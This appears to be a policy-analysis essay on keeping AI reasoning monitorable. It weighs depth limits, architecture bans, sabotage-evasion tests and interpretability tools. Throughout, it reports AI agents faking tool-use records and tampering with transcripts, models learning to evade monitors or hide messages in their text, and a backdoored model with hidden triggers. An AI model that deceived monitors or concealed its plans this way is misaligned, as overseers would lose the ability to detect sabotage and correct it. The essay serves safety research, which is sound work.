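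Stored memories cause the opposite problem if they are saved as vectors rather than text, because the chain then has no natural end. If a model saves vectors after one session, reads them in the next and saves new ones, each session can build on hidden work from all the earlier ones. After 1,000 sessions, the invented model's depth reaches 8.6 million, the same as after 1,000 continuous thoughts in a single answer.

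Redwood finds slow loops less worrying than fast ones and mentions a possible exemption for loops that repeat only once a day or once a week. The exemption seems unwise for a stopping rule, because a private memory that lasts for weeks would let a model keep track of a long plan.

Sharing stored vectors between loops, as Huginn's designers did to save memory, can create the same kind of chain by accident. With some forms of sharing, an early loop at one token can read what a late loop computed at the previous token. The hidden chain then grows with every token, even if the model runs only a few loops per token. A limit on loops per token would miss this growth, but NLS depth includes it if the developer measures a whole answer and not just a single token.

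The limit's most serious gap is that it doesn't cover text that training has made illegible. If reinforcement learning turns the chain of thought into private shorthand, the NLS depth stays the same. It also stays the same when a developer teaches a model to do several written steps in one pass, or trains a shallow model to imitate the output of a very deep one. Redwood warns that a shallow model trained this way might learn to hide messages in its text, and asks companies to say when they use deep models as teachers.

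Redwood decided against requiring the text to stay legible, partly because a developer wouldn't know its score until training was over. Such a requirement would also tempt developers to train the text to look like clean English, and OpenAI has seen a model learn to hide its intent under similar pressure.

A paraphrase test would be harder to satisfy with tidy wording. A second model rewords each stretch of reasoning, and researchers check whether the first model can still finish the task. If its reasoning depended on a private code in the wording, its performance should drop. But existing models already perform slightly worse when the rewording removes words such as "maybe", and researchers can't run the test until the model exists. The test belongs with the monitorability tests, as a check on what depth doesn't measure.

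### Ban, ceiling or review

A rule could use depth in three ways. It could ban unbounded recurrence, meaning any design whose longest hidden chain grows in proportion to the number of tokens, thoughts or sessions. It could set a ceiling on depth, or it could require a review whenever depth rises sharply.

The ban's great advantage is that it needs no exact number. An ordinary transformer passes because its depth barely grows as the text gets longer. A model that feeds a vector back at every token fails by so much that a factor-of-two disagreement about how to count would not change the result. But a developer could get around the ban by adding a cap. A model limited to 500 continuous thoughts per answer, or to 50 loops, is technically bounded. Coconut itself would pass because it uses a fixed number of vectors.

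A ceiling would deal with these cases, but no one knows where to set it. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* discusses a threshold proposed by the researcher Fabien Roger, who considers a model to rely mainly on text if it never does more than 100,000 serial operations without going through words. He counts operations more coarsely than Redwood and puts one pass through GPT-3 at about 400, so his threshold would allow 250 passes in a row.

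Geoffrey Irving, who asked specialists in circuit complexity about this kind of limit, thinks it is far too generous. They told him that limiting a circuit's depth achieves little unless the limit is very low. He says a developer that allowed hundreds of layers between tokens and called this safe would be relying on "a fake bound".

The post also gives two rough estimates of how depth affects a model's abilities. In a study of open models, increasing the number of layers by a factor of 1.3 doubled the time horizon without written reasoning. The post's author worked on the study but has limited confidence in the number. Joey Yudelson estimated that doubling a model's ability to evade monitors in SHADE-Arena, a test in which models try to complete secret side tasks, would take six to eight times as many layers. Both estimates are for real layers, and loops probably add less. The table applies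 each estimate to the invented model.

| Basis for a ceiling | Multiple of one pass | NLS depth |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon without written reasoning doubles | 1.3 | 11,180 |
| Deepest open text-reasoning model | about 2 | 17,000 |
| Ability to evade monitors doubles | 6 to 8 | 51,600 to 68,800 |
| Roger's line | 250 | 2,150,000 |

The highest of these ceilings is almost 200 times the lowest, so the choice matters. The Hugging Face attack is a reason to stay well below Roger's line. OpenAI's agents tampered with their transcripts and faked records of their tool use. An agent that can do this only has to work out in its head how to deceive the monitor for a while, and can then plan the rest of its escape unobserved. The post's author makes an informed guess that twice GPT-4's depth probably wouldn't be enough for a robust deception of this kind, but that 10 or 20 times might be.

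Ceilings also go out of date. At 22% growth a year, the invented model's successors would pass 17,000 in about three and a half years without any change in design. A regulator would then have to raise the ceiling or stop ordinary scaling too.

A review doesn't need a precise number, and it handles false alarms much better than a halt does. DeepSeek could explain its rescaling routine, and Google could show its tests of DiffusionGemma. But a review won't stop anything unless the rule specifies what happens after a bad result, and it has to take place while the design is still a prototype. The next table sets the ceiling at 34,000, twice the figure for the deepest open model, and uses Redwood's standard for what is readable.

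| Design | Ban on unbounded recurrence | Ceiling of 34,000 | Review after a sharp rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented stack run twice | Allows | Allows | Reviews |
| Invented stack run 10 times | Allows | Stops | Reviews |
| 1,000 continuous thoughts, no cap | Stops | Stops | Reviews |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Allows | Allows | May review needlessly |
| Kimi-K3 | Allows | Allows | Reviews |
| DiffusionGemma | Allows, as revisions have a limit | Stops | Reviews |
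| Vector memories that build on each other | Stops | Stops after a few sessions | Reviews |
| 1,000 agents that pool vectors once | Allows | Allows | Reviews, but the depth looks modest |
| Text that training has made illegible | Allows | Allows | Does not start |

The ban and the review work best together. The ban would apply before training to designs that could remove the need for text, and the review would cover moderate increases, where the evidence from small models is mixed. A ceiling on depth is still useful as a backstop in case developers use caps to evade the ban. It could be loose, say ten times the depth of the deepest open text-reasoning model, or 170,000. The invented model with a cap of 500 continuous thoughts would have a depth of 4.3 million, about 25 times the ceiling.

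Unless its vectors count as readable, DiffusionGemma has a maximum depth of 608,016 on Google's calculator, so even a ceiling that loose would probably stop it. The rule would have to let a developer prove by testing that the intermediate steps are readable, because a calculation from the design alone can't prove this.

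## Three proposed rules: ban the architecture, require a passed test, allow no further decline

A depth calculation can show which designs leave room for a lot of hidden reasoning, but not whether a rule should forbid those designs, allow them if the finished model passes a test, or allow them only while monitoring gets no worse. In 2026, researchers argued for each of these rules. Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, proposed the test in an online discussion about how to ban neuralese. The case for banning the architecture came in a reply in the same discussion. Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October, proposed the rule against further decline.

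| Rule | What it halts | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ban the architecture | Training a model with the banned design | Before training, from the design alone |
| Require a passed test | Use of the model inside the company | After training, if the model can complete serious sabotage unnoticed |
| Allow no further decline | Any development that makes models harder to monitor | As soon as someone expects or measures a decline |

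### Require a passed test

Hubinger begins with companies' reports on the risk from misaligned models. He thinks the reports' most important argument at present is that a model couldn't carry out sophisticated sabotage, such as quietly corrupting the company's research, without auditors or monitors catching it. The argument depends on the fact that current models find such sabotage too hard to plan without writing and aren't good at keeping things out of what they write. Astra's controllability scores suggest that models are already getting better at keeping things out.

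Hubinger concludes that neuralese is bad almost entirely because it would help a model hide sabotage, and only to the extent that it does. He takes the same view of training the chain of thought directly. People who defend these techniques mostly argue that humans could still oversee the models. They say that rewarding good reasoning might teach a model to write out more of its thinking, and that interpretability tools, which read a model's internal vectors, might replace the missing text. Hubinger replies that if the defenders are right, they should be able to demonstrate it in a test.

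His rule would let a company use a model internally only if the model still fails to complete serious sabotage tasks without a monitor noticing. Testers give the model an ordinary job and a difficult harmful task to do secretly at the same time, and they draw out as much of its ability as they reasonably can. A monitor about as capable as the model looks for anything suspicious, using whatever interpretability tools the company uses in practice. The rule would block a model that could fool the monitor, even if nothing in its past behavior suggested that it would try.

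Hubinger thinks believers in chain-of-thought monitoring and sceptics could both agree to this without conceding the argument before the test. Believers expect a model that reasons in vectors to slip past the monitor, in which case the rule would keep it out of use, while sceptics expect other tools to catch it, in which case the rule would restrict very little. Another advantage over a fixed limit on capability, according to the reply, is that a company can raise the limit by improving its tools, so signing up doesn't mean staying at today's level forever.

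A blocked company has two ways to resume. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the rule requires the monitor to catch 95 of every 100 sabotage attempts. The monitor catches 97 of the old model's attempts but only 70 from a new model with more loops. The company could add a tool that reads the new model's vectors and run the test again. If the tool raises the count to 97, the company can use the new model. Otherwise it can return to the old design.

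The rule also applies when the architecture stays the same. If ordinary scaling makes a model good enough at unwritten reasoning to get past the monitor, the company has to stop relying on text and find a better method of oversight. One commenter therefore called the proposal partly a cap on capability, since companies keep spending more computation on each token and want their models to use fewer tokens. Hubinger accepts that his rule is in some sense a capability limit, but says better oversight can always lift it. He would also start with something milder than a full ban, perhaps a joint statement or a promise of transparency.

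The easiest way to game the test is for the testers not to try very hard, and Hubinger says that how hard they should try is probably the trickiest question. For now, he would train the model on the sabotage tasks and reward it for getting past the monitor. He expects current models would still fail to get past it. He thinks this test would be too strict in the long run, and experiments by Emmons and colleagues suggest why. With enough training against a monitor, their models eventually learned to evade it completely. Hubinger would prefer a test that puts about as much pressure on the chain of thought as the company's ordinary training does.

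The difficulty of the test then depends on the company's account of its own training. A company could understate how much pressure it put on the model's reasoning, or it might not know. OpenAI is only "fairly confident" that it put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.

A company could also pass by using a better monitor in the test than it runs every day. OpenAI's purpose-built sabotage monitor did better on Astra than its production system. Hubinger's wording limits the interpretability tools to those in normal use. A finished rule should also limit the monitor's computing power to what it has in normal use.

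Another commenter asked how anyone could still rely on monitoring after the summer's security incidents. The Hugging Face attack doesn't refute the argument for monitoring, because investigators could reconstruct much of the attack from the agents' chains of thought, but they did so afterwards. Even if a monitor catches every sabotage attempt in testing, a model can still do damage if nobody acts on an alarm in time. A company would therefore have to show both that its monitor detects sabotage and that its staff respond in time.

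If latent reasoning proves harmless, the new design passes the test, and the developer loses little beyond the work of running it. The greater loss would come from keeping a capable and well-behaved model out of use only because it could have fooled the monitor.

### Ban the architecture

The reply's author called Hubinger's proposal reasonable and tentatively preferred it to no commitment, but argued that companies should also promise not to train neuralese models.

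Its main argument is that by the time a test blocks a finished model, many people have put a lot of work into it and have strong reasons to ship it. They can argue that the testers tried too hard, or that results from an artificial setting don't carry over to real use. The respondent expects the same fight over every new model, with the pressure always towards deployment.

That pressure would affect both of Hubinger's ways to resume. If the company improves its monitoring, someone has to decide whether the improvement is large enough. If it goes back to the old design, it has to pay for the training run again. The respondent expects companies to settle for something in between, such as a little fine-tuning to "fix" the model's monitorability. A ban moves the argument earlier, when stopping costs less. Redwood Research makes the same point in a footnote to its own, milder proposal, and this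 is one reason it wants its monitorability reports to include research prototypes.

Another part of the reply is that tests cover only a few behaviours that people already know to look for, whereas a chain of thought can reveal things nobody planned to measure. In the scheming study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, for example, only the chain of thought revealed that the trained models were reasoning more about being tested, so a good score alone would have left this unnoticed.

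The respondent also mentions the claim that neuralese may make scheming itself more likely. Hubinger's test would not address this because it measures what a model can do, regardless of its goals. The claim remains speculative because the experiments on looped and latent models haven't tested it.

In reply to the point about timing, Hubinger said he thinks it is easier to get a new design removed from the next training run once there is clear evidence that it harms monitorability. This is plausible as a claim about persuasion, because an engineer who wants the efficiency gain can dismiss a theoretical worry more easily than a test in which the monitor misses a third of the sabotage.

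The respondent agreed that evidence would help but doubted that it would arrive in time. A new architecture might not change a model's ability to reason without writing at first, but could make that ability grow faster over later generations. The table gives an invented example in which the time horizon without written reasoning, in minutes, grows by 25% per generation with the old design and 50% with the new one.

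| Generation | Old design | New design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | None |
| 2 | 5.0 | 6.0 | 20% |
| 3 | 6.3 | 9.0 | 44% |
| 4 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 73% |

If the test can only detect differences above 30%, the first two generations look safe and the problem becomes visible in the third. In practice the evidence would be even weaker, because a company that has switched designs probably won't train full-size models of the old kind for comparison. The second column would then be a forecast, which defenders of the new design could dispute. By the third generation, the company would also have built its software and later training methods around the new architecture. The respondent concludes that the best time to object is before companies invest heavily, and while the political will to act is unusually strong.

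This is a strong argument for acting before the evidence is complete, but not against gathering more. Comparing prototypes of both designs at several sizes could reveal the faster growth before the expensive run, unless that growth appears only after reinforcement learning on a large model.

OpenAI's handling of Astra partly supports each of them. OpenAI released the model despite the measured drop in monitorability, much as the respondent would have predicted. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which shows that a company can refuse to release a finished model when the evidence is clear. But holding back one version for a few weeks is a much smaller sacrifice than abandoning the design behind a family of models.

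A developer would try to get around the ban through its definition. Another participant in the discussion said people use "neuralese" to mean two things. The first is written reasoning that training has made unreadable, which this commenter thinks companies will certainly have to deal with. The second is an architecture with unbounded serial depth, which the commenter thinks is less likely to become a problem (perhaps 25%) but could quickly become much more dangerous. Only the architecture has a precise mathematical definition.

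Unbounded recurrence is clear enough for a binding rule because depth measures can identify it, though a different commenter thought all these terms too vague. The commenter was right about reasoning that has drifted from readable English, so a company could comply with the ban while its models' written reasoning became unreadable.

If latent reasoning proves harmless, the ban would sacrifice more efficiency than the other two rules, since it forbids the design regardless of any test result. Nobody knows how large that loss would be. Delaney and colleagues informally asked a group of technically minded AI safety people how much more efficient neuralese would be by the time of AGI, meaning AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks. The median answer was ten times, but answers varied hugely. Delaney and colleagues guessed that coordination would probably fail if neuralese were more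 than about three times as efficient. The full-bandwidth transformer, which still writes text, gained the equivalent of about 1.5 times as much training data, so on present evidence a ban would not sacrifice very much efficiency.

A ban could also do harm if it held for a few years and then collapsed. Developers would be free to apply all the computing power they had accumulated to the new architectures, which could produce a dangerous jump in capability. This risk is a good reason to plan in advance how a ban would end. Because of it, Delaney and colleagues were undecided about whether preserving the chain of thought was worthwhile, although they leaned toward preserving it.

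### Allow no further decline

Korbak, Wang and Balesni set out their rule in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, an 8 October letter to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They write that as long as the industry relies on monitorability for safety, companies "should not move forward with developments that further decrease monitorability". The letter is much firmer than the 2025 position paper by Korbak and colleagues, which only asked developers to consider the effects of their decisions. Christoph Winter takes a position close to the letter's in *Suspicious Minds* (2026), written for the legal site Lawfare, where he holds that advances in capability must not come at the expense of people's ability to scrutinise AI.

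The word "developments" covers far more than architecture. It could include a change to reinforcement learning, a new source of training data, or an effort to make models write less. This breadth is the rule's main advantage over a ban, because it protects what overseers actually use. It also makes the rule very demanding, as research from OpenAI showed a month later.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) lists Korbak and Pachocki among its authors. The study measured monitorability indirectly, by testing what models can do without written reasoning and how well they can control their chain of thought. Better initial training and some architecture changes improved unwritten reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-written text could increase control over the chain of thought. The researchers call both measures imperfect,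 but conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as companies scale toward more intelligent systems.

In the dispute over Astra, these findings are consistent with OpenAI's claim that architecture didn't explain the rise in controllability, since they link the rise to reinforcement learning and model-written data. But they also confirm that architecture can affect how much a model can do without writing anything.

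They also mean that a strict ban on further decline would immediately stop much of ordinary AI development. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports from pre-deployment testing that several of the properties that make AI systems monitorable are weakening. Some supporters might welcome a general halt. Wang said she had joined 1,385 others in signing a petition asking the US government to pace AI development, and according to the petition, 394 of the signatories are OpenAI employees. But a company willing to give up one risky architecture might well refuse a rule against training better models of the usual kind.

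A narrower version would forbid only the avoidable part of a decline. In another invented example, scaling up the old design would lower the share of sabotage a monitor catches from 90% to 88%, while a new design with the same overall ability would lower it to 75%. The strict rule would stop both, but the narrower one would stop only the new design, because the company could have reached the same ability with the old design and avoided 13 of the 15 points of decline. The narrower rule would also cover avoidable declines caused by training mistakes. Like any rule that permits small drops, it also needs an absolute limit.

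A company could escape either version by claiming that it no longer relies on monitorability. OpenAI came close to claiming this when it defended Astra by calling alignment the main protection and monitoring an additional layer. A rule could prevent this escape by naming the safety arguments a company has to check. If any of them depends on monitoring, even to show that the model is aligned, the company still relies on monitoring.

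A company might also say that better monitoring of actions or internal vectors makes up for the lost text. That could be true, in which case monitorability has not declined overall. The letter refers to monitorability in general, so an improvement in other methods ought to count if outsiders can verify it.

If latent reasoning proves harmless, how much development the rule would needlessly block depends on what "harmless" means. Developers could proceed with a design that leaves monitors as effective as before, so the rule would block less than a ban would. They would still have to stop if a design made monitoring worse but never led to misconduct, and in that case the rule would block about as much as a ban.

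#### The dismissals

The letter's immediate subject was the dismissals, which OpenAI and the researchers explain differently. Understanding AI reports the reasons the researchers say OpenAI gave them. Korbak was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, the organisation OpenAI had invited to investigate the Hugging Face attack. He says talking to METR was his job. Balesni was told he had talked too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking company secrets, and he denies sharing any. Wang was told she had accessed an executive's email. She says OpenAI had given her the access for recruiting, that she had asked for its removal, and that when she opened a sensitive email by accident, she reported it within minutes.

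Korbak believes the real reason was his warnings about the loss of monitoring. All three deny being the source for The Information's report on Astra. They say the report damaged their efforts to agree with other companies on limits for unmonitorable architectures.

OpenAI said in a statement on 9 October, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, that an investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the breach of trust went beyond what the letter covers, and denied that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. OpenAI hasn't published the evidence, so outsiders have no good way to tell which account is right.

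OpenAI did agree that preserving monitorability "requires an industry-wide commitment, including from OpenAI". Supporting that aim is easier than promising to stop. thezvi points out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have expressed strong support whether or not it meant it. The dispute matters for all three rules because companies and regulators would depend on employees to report when a model was getting harder to monitor. Employees may not report a decline if they think discussing it with outsiders could get them fired.

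#### An agreed limit instead

Pachocki proposes common limits based partly on perplexity. This can be read as an alternative to forbidding every decline, because developers could continue until they reached the limits. He expects new capabilities to emerge when log-perplexity reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.70. He also expects the main methods for checking alignment to weaken further, and models to be aware more often that they are being tested.

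An agreed limit would be easier for companies to accept than stopping now, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, endorsed the proposal. But Pachocki named neither a first limit nor a date, according to *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* (do Rosario, 2026). Without them, a company can support the proposal and continue developing frontier AI.

The measure would also need adjusting between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict the same 1,000-word passage equally well, each with a total error of 1,000 units. If one splits the passage into 1,300 tokens and the other into 1,700, they score 0.77 and 0.59 per token. The second would be past a limit of 0.68 although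 it predicts no worse and no better than the first. Dividing the total error by the number of characters would remove the difference.

### Using the rules together

The reply proposed combining the ban with Hubinger's test. The ban would settle the most contentious design decisions before the money was spent, which would relieve some of the pressure on the test. It would also give interpretability researchers more time and, if the claim about scheming is right, make scheming less likely. The test would cover cases the ban can't, including ordinary models that learn to do more of their reasoning without writing it out.

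Combining the ban with the sabotage test is better than using either rule alone, mainly because they have different weaknesses. A company could satisfy the ban with a model whose written reasoning had become useless, but that model should do badly in the sabotage test. If a company passed the test through luck or weak testing, the ban would still prohibit it from moving to an architecture with unlimited hidden reasoning.

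Moderate changes, such as going from two loops to six, remain difficult. A ban on unbounded recurrence doesn't cover them, and the argument over the test comes after training, as the reply's author feared. The narrower rule against avoidable decline would help. The company would compare looped and ordinary prototypes of equal ability, and drop the looped design if it was clearly harder to monitor. This rule would not stop ordinary scaling, but the sabotage test would still limit how far monitoring could decline overall.

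Companies could also decide in advance what counts as a good result. Redwood Research asks them to publish a policy stating which architectures they think could greatly increase latent reasoning, what test results would show that such a design is acceptable, and how they plan to trade performance against monitorability. It would also like them to disclose roughly how much of their research effort goes into these designs. None of this requires a halt, but a company that published its standard before training would find it harder to lower that standard after spending heavily on a model.

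Outside evaluators could decide whether the model met the standard. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes an arrangement fairly close to this. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months and assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert oversight, that strong testing does not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will have access to unreleased models and training records. thezvi approves of the choice of evaluators but says they will have less than the employee-level access Altman had promised. Apollo's work will end in two published reports. A stopping rule would also need to specify what OpenAI must do if the findings are bad.

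The respondent also suggested replacing the pass mark with a promise to publish. Companies would report the monitorability of every model they used internally, and an outside body would check the methods and the full results. With no score to reach, companies would have less reason to game the tests. They could also include tests too unreliable to serve as a pass mark, such as having auditors look for a bad tendency that a red team has secretly given a model. This seems sensible for new tests, but publication alone can't stop a company from using an unsafe model. Serious sabotage could do harm before the report comes out, so for that risk a company should have to pass the test before it uses the model.

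The ban in this combination should apply only to large models, so that researchers can still train and study smaller ones. A ban on all latent-reasoning research would prevent anyone from producing the evidence Hubinger wants or discovering that the danger was smaller than expected. Redwood Research's reporting proposal covers models at least as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, and the ban could use the same threshold. It would also cover a large ordinary model that a developer converted to latent reasoning late in training, because it would apply to the final architecture and not just the one at the start of training.

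If latent reasoning turned out to be safe, the combined rule would still have deprived companies of a more efficient design for as long as the ban lasted. That loss is probably small at present. Adopting the design after a ban ends would be much easier than abandoning it after building three generations of models on it. This difference justifies an early ban on unbounded recurrence at large scale, even with incomplete evidence, but not a ban on every loop. The evidence that a few extra loops cause harm is mixed, and a company can still test each increase before making the next.

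## Reading internal states: the condition for lifting a halt

A temporary ban on unbounded recurrence needs a stated condition for lifting it. The usual proposal is to lift it once a tool lets people and monitors read a model's internal vectors as well as they now read its text, because switching to latent reasoning would then reduce oversight very little. Anthropic published two ambitious tools of this kind in 2026, both for ordinary transformers. Other researchers have tried simpler tools on small latent-reasoning models.

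### Translating vectors into sentences

The tool that revealed Claude Opus 4.6's unwritten awareness of tests is called a natural language autoencoder. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues make it from two extra copies of the model they are studying. One copy, the verbalizer, receives a single internal vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and produces an estimate of the vector. The closer the estimate is to the original vector, the more reward the verbalizer receives.

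Nobody has a list of correct descriptions to train on, so the quality of the reconstruction serves as the standard. The researchers measure it as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average squared error of the reconstruction ÷ average squared error of always guessing the mean vector)

If guessing the mean gives an error of 100 and the reconstructor's error is 30, the score is 0.7. First training both copies on summaries of text by Claude Opus 4.5 brings the score to 0.3 or 0.4. Training on reconstruction then raises it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

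The descriptions can reveal things nobody thought to ask about. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model was already treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it answered. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but not the answer.

Anthropic also tested the autoencoder in an auditing game. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit the supposed biases of the system that scores its answers, for instance by putting chocolate in every recipe, and to conceal why. An AI auditor had to find the one motive behind the model's dozens of odd habits. Without access to the training data, it succeeded in 12% to 15% of attempts with the autoencoder and in under 3% with other tools. The test covered only one model with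 one implanted motive, so it doesn't show what share of hidden motives auditors would find.

The result also depended on which layer the researchers examined. An autoencoder trained on a layer just before the middle of the model detected the motive, while one trained on a layer two-thirds of the way up detected individual biases but not the motive connecting them. An auditor looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to choose.

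### Why a good reconstruction can come with a false description

The training rewards a description for helping the reconstructor, whether or not it is true or even readable, so the two copies could end up using a private code. In some early runs without the practice summaries, the descriptions turned into garbled text while the score kept rising. The researchers tested the finished tool for such a code by rewording the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the tool probably doesn't rely on a private code.

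A description in plain English can still be wrong. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer's description included the title of a chronicle, the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, that the passage never mentioned. If the reconstructor associates that title with Korean court history, the false detail helps it produce roughly the right vector. Over training, reconstruction improved but the rate of false claims stayed about the same. Deleting a true claim usually worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim.

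Researchers can check a claim about the passage by reading it, but not a claim that the model suspects a trap. To check the second kind, they look for themes that recur over several tokens and then intervene. In one test, Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's own vector. The rhyme changed as intended about half the time. A successful edit is better evidence than a high score because it shows that the described content affects what the model does.

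The tool can also leave things out. A score of 0.7 means 30% of the variance is missing, and the missing part could be what matters. The model may be unable to put some information into words, such as the trigger for a planted backdoor. Coverage is also limited because each vector's description takes hundreds of tokens to generate. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to read every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

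### Finding the words a model is ready to use

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which Anthropic published in July 2026, describes a method that needs fewer resources. The title refers to a neuroscience theory that the brain makes a small share of its information available to many processes at once, for use in speech and deliberate reasoning. The paper argues that language models have a set of representations with a similar role.

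To find them, the researchers use what they call the Jacobian lens. They calculate how a tiny change to a vector in a middle layer would alter the model's final vectors, at the same token and at later ones. Averaging this over 1,000 texts gives one matrix, J, for each layer. The averaging removes effects peculiar to one text and leaves the vector's general tendency to make the model say certain words. The readout for a vector h is then:

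word probabilities = softmax(W × norm(J × h))

W is the matrix the model normally uses to score possible next tokens, norm rescales the vector, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Once J exists, a reading takes one extra matrix multiplication per layer.

When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completes the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appears in neither the question nor the answer. Swapping the representation of "spider" for that of "ant" changes the answer from 8 to 6. On 50 questions of this type, such swaps produced the intended answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in Haiku 4.5.

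The representations that the lens finds account for at most 10% of the variance in the model's vectors, but they influence reasoning much more than that share suggests. In another test, the researchers split the vector for each unspoken concept into the part the lens can read and the much larger remainder. Swapping the readable part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials, and swapping the remainder did so in 28%. When they also stopped the remainder from influencing the readable part, the success rate for swapping the remainder fell to 6%. An autoencoder with a high reconstruction score could therefore still miss something important, if the variance it fails to capture includes the representations that influence reasoning most.

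Other behaviour bypasses the readable part. The researchers gave the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its internal representations. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the passage's language, but it still wrote fluent Spanish when asked to continue the passage. A harmful habit that training had made automatic might bypass the lens in the same way. The lens also lists single tokens without showing how they relate, so "user", "deceive" and "avoid" could indicate a plan to deceive or a decision not to. The researchers decline to claim that reading these representations is enough to monitor a model's alignment.

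These experiments used Claude models that pass through their layers once per token, so they provide indirect evidence about recurrent models, some of it encouraging. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without writing anything down, the lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at later layers. A few loops through the same layers might be just as easy to follow, although the lens would probably need a separate matrix for each loop, because a vector in an early loop goes through more computation before it affects the output.

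It is less clear how well the lens would work on continuous thought. The researchers suggest that models reason in word-like representations because producing words is the only thing they can do. An ordinary model also has to write out intermediate results when a calculation is too long for its layers. A model that feeds its vectors back to itself can skip that step, so training would do less to keep those vectors close to words. If that explanation is right, the lens could work worst on the designs that a halt is meant to stop.

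### Tools tested on latent-reasoning models

Small latent-reasoning models have so far been fairly easy to read when they answer correctly. *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) converted each latent vector in Coconut and CODI models into its ten likeliest tokens, then searched these for the steps of a known solution. For a problem involving 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each, Coconut's vectors gave 30, 40 and 70, in that order, with uninformative tokens in between. On arithmetic, the search recovered a full expected solution for up to 65% to 93% of correct answers. On logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer without any latent vectors, so there was little point in reading the vectors.

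An overseer looking for misconduct has no known solution to search for. Dilgren and Wiegreffe therefore also propose candidate steps and check them by changing the question. For example, if each crossword took 12 minutes, the 30 should become 36. They found a verified chain of reasoning for most correct answers but only a minority of wrong ones. This is worrying because oversight matters most when a model does something unexpected.

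The chains were also short. In *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, Liang and Pan (2026) decoded every intermediate value from CODI in calculations with two or three steps, far fewer than in a plan that would fill thousands of lines of text.

Another approach is to make the vectors readable during training. *SIM-CoT* (Wei and colleagues, 2025) uses a decoder that turns each vector into a written step. The decoder also stops the vectors from collapsing into near-copies of each other, as they do in failed training runs. After training, a developer can discard the decoder or keep it to read the model. But the decoder learns to write the step that a worked solution would contain, and the model could also use the same vector for something else. Ferreira and colleagues found that translating latent vectors into text helped monitors detect reliance on hints in mathematics but was little use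 on common-sense questions. The decoder also needs written steps to learn from, and nobody would have those for a method of reasoning that a model invented during reinforcement learning.

In *Ulterior Motives*, Ramjee (2026) looked for bad intentions directly by training a Coconut-style GPT-2 on short social scenarios, each with a moral and an immoral line of reasoning. Ramjee also added two artificial tokens, an arming trigger and a release trigger. The arming trigger accompanied immoral reasoning, but the model learned to act on that reasoning only when the release trigger was also present.

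| Triggers in the prompt | Reasoning in training | Moral answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | Moral | 94.2% |
| Arming only | Immoral | 91.7% |
| Release only | Moral | 93.8% |
| Both | Immoral | 12.4% |

Someone who saw only the answers could hardly tell the armed model and the harmless one apart. Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the release trigger, then tested them on prompts with only the arming trigger and prompts with none. A probe on the first of the six latent vectors was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later vector and reached 58.3% on the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee concludes that the model plans early and suppresses the plan later, and that monitors should concentrate on the early vectors.

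The experiment doesn't rule out a simpler explanation, that the probes detected traces of the arming trigger rather than immoral reasoning. The trigger was present in every case the probes had to flag and absent from every other case, in both training and testing. A useful control would be a model that sees the same trigger token but never learns to associate it with anything bad. Ramjee notes other limits, including the model's small size and the artificial backdoor. A developer would also lack the labelled examples of bad reasoning that the probes learned from.

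### Whether a halt would help the tools

The powerful tools for reading internal states were built for large ordinary models, while the latent-reasoning models in these studies had about a billion parameters or fewer. The case for a halt starts from this gap, because a halt would give researchers time to close it before anyone depended on a large latent-reasoning model.

Readable text also helps researchers find mistakes in the tools. In the blackmail test, the autoencoder's descriptions showed less test awareness than Opus 4.6's own text, partly because the researchers sampled only 50 tokens from each long response. But even the descriptions of tokens right next to a written remark about being tested did not mention testing. If the model had reasoned only in vectors, this failure would have made it look as if the model didn't suspect a test.

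The opposing view, close to Achiam's, is that developers who can use a model's written reasoning will put off funding anything better. Anthropic's record is some evidence against this, since it built both tools while its models still reasoned in text and used them to find what the text left out, though other companies may not do the same. The opposing view has a stronger technical argument, that researchers need recurrent models to develop tools for them. If the ban exempts small models, researchers can start with those, but they won't learn whether the tools still work at frontier scale.

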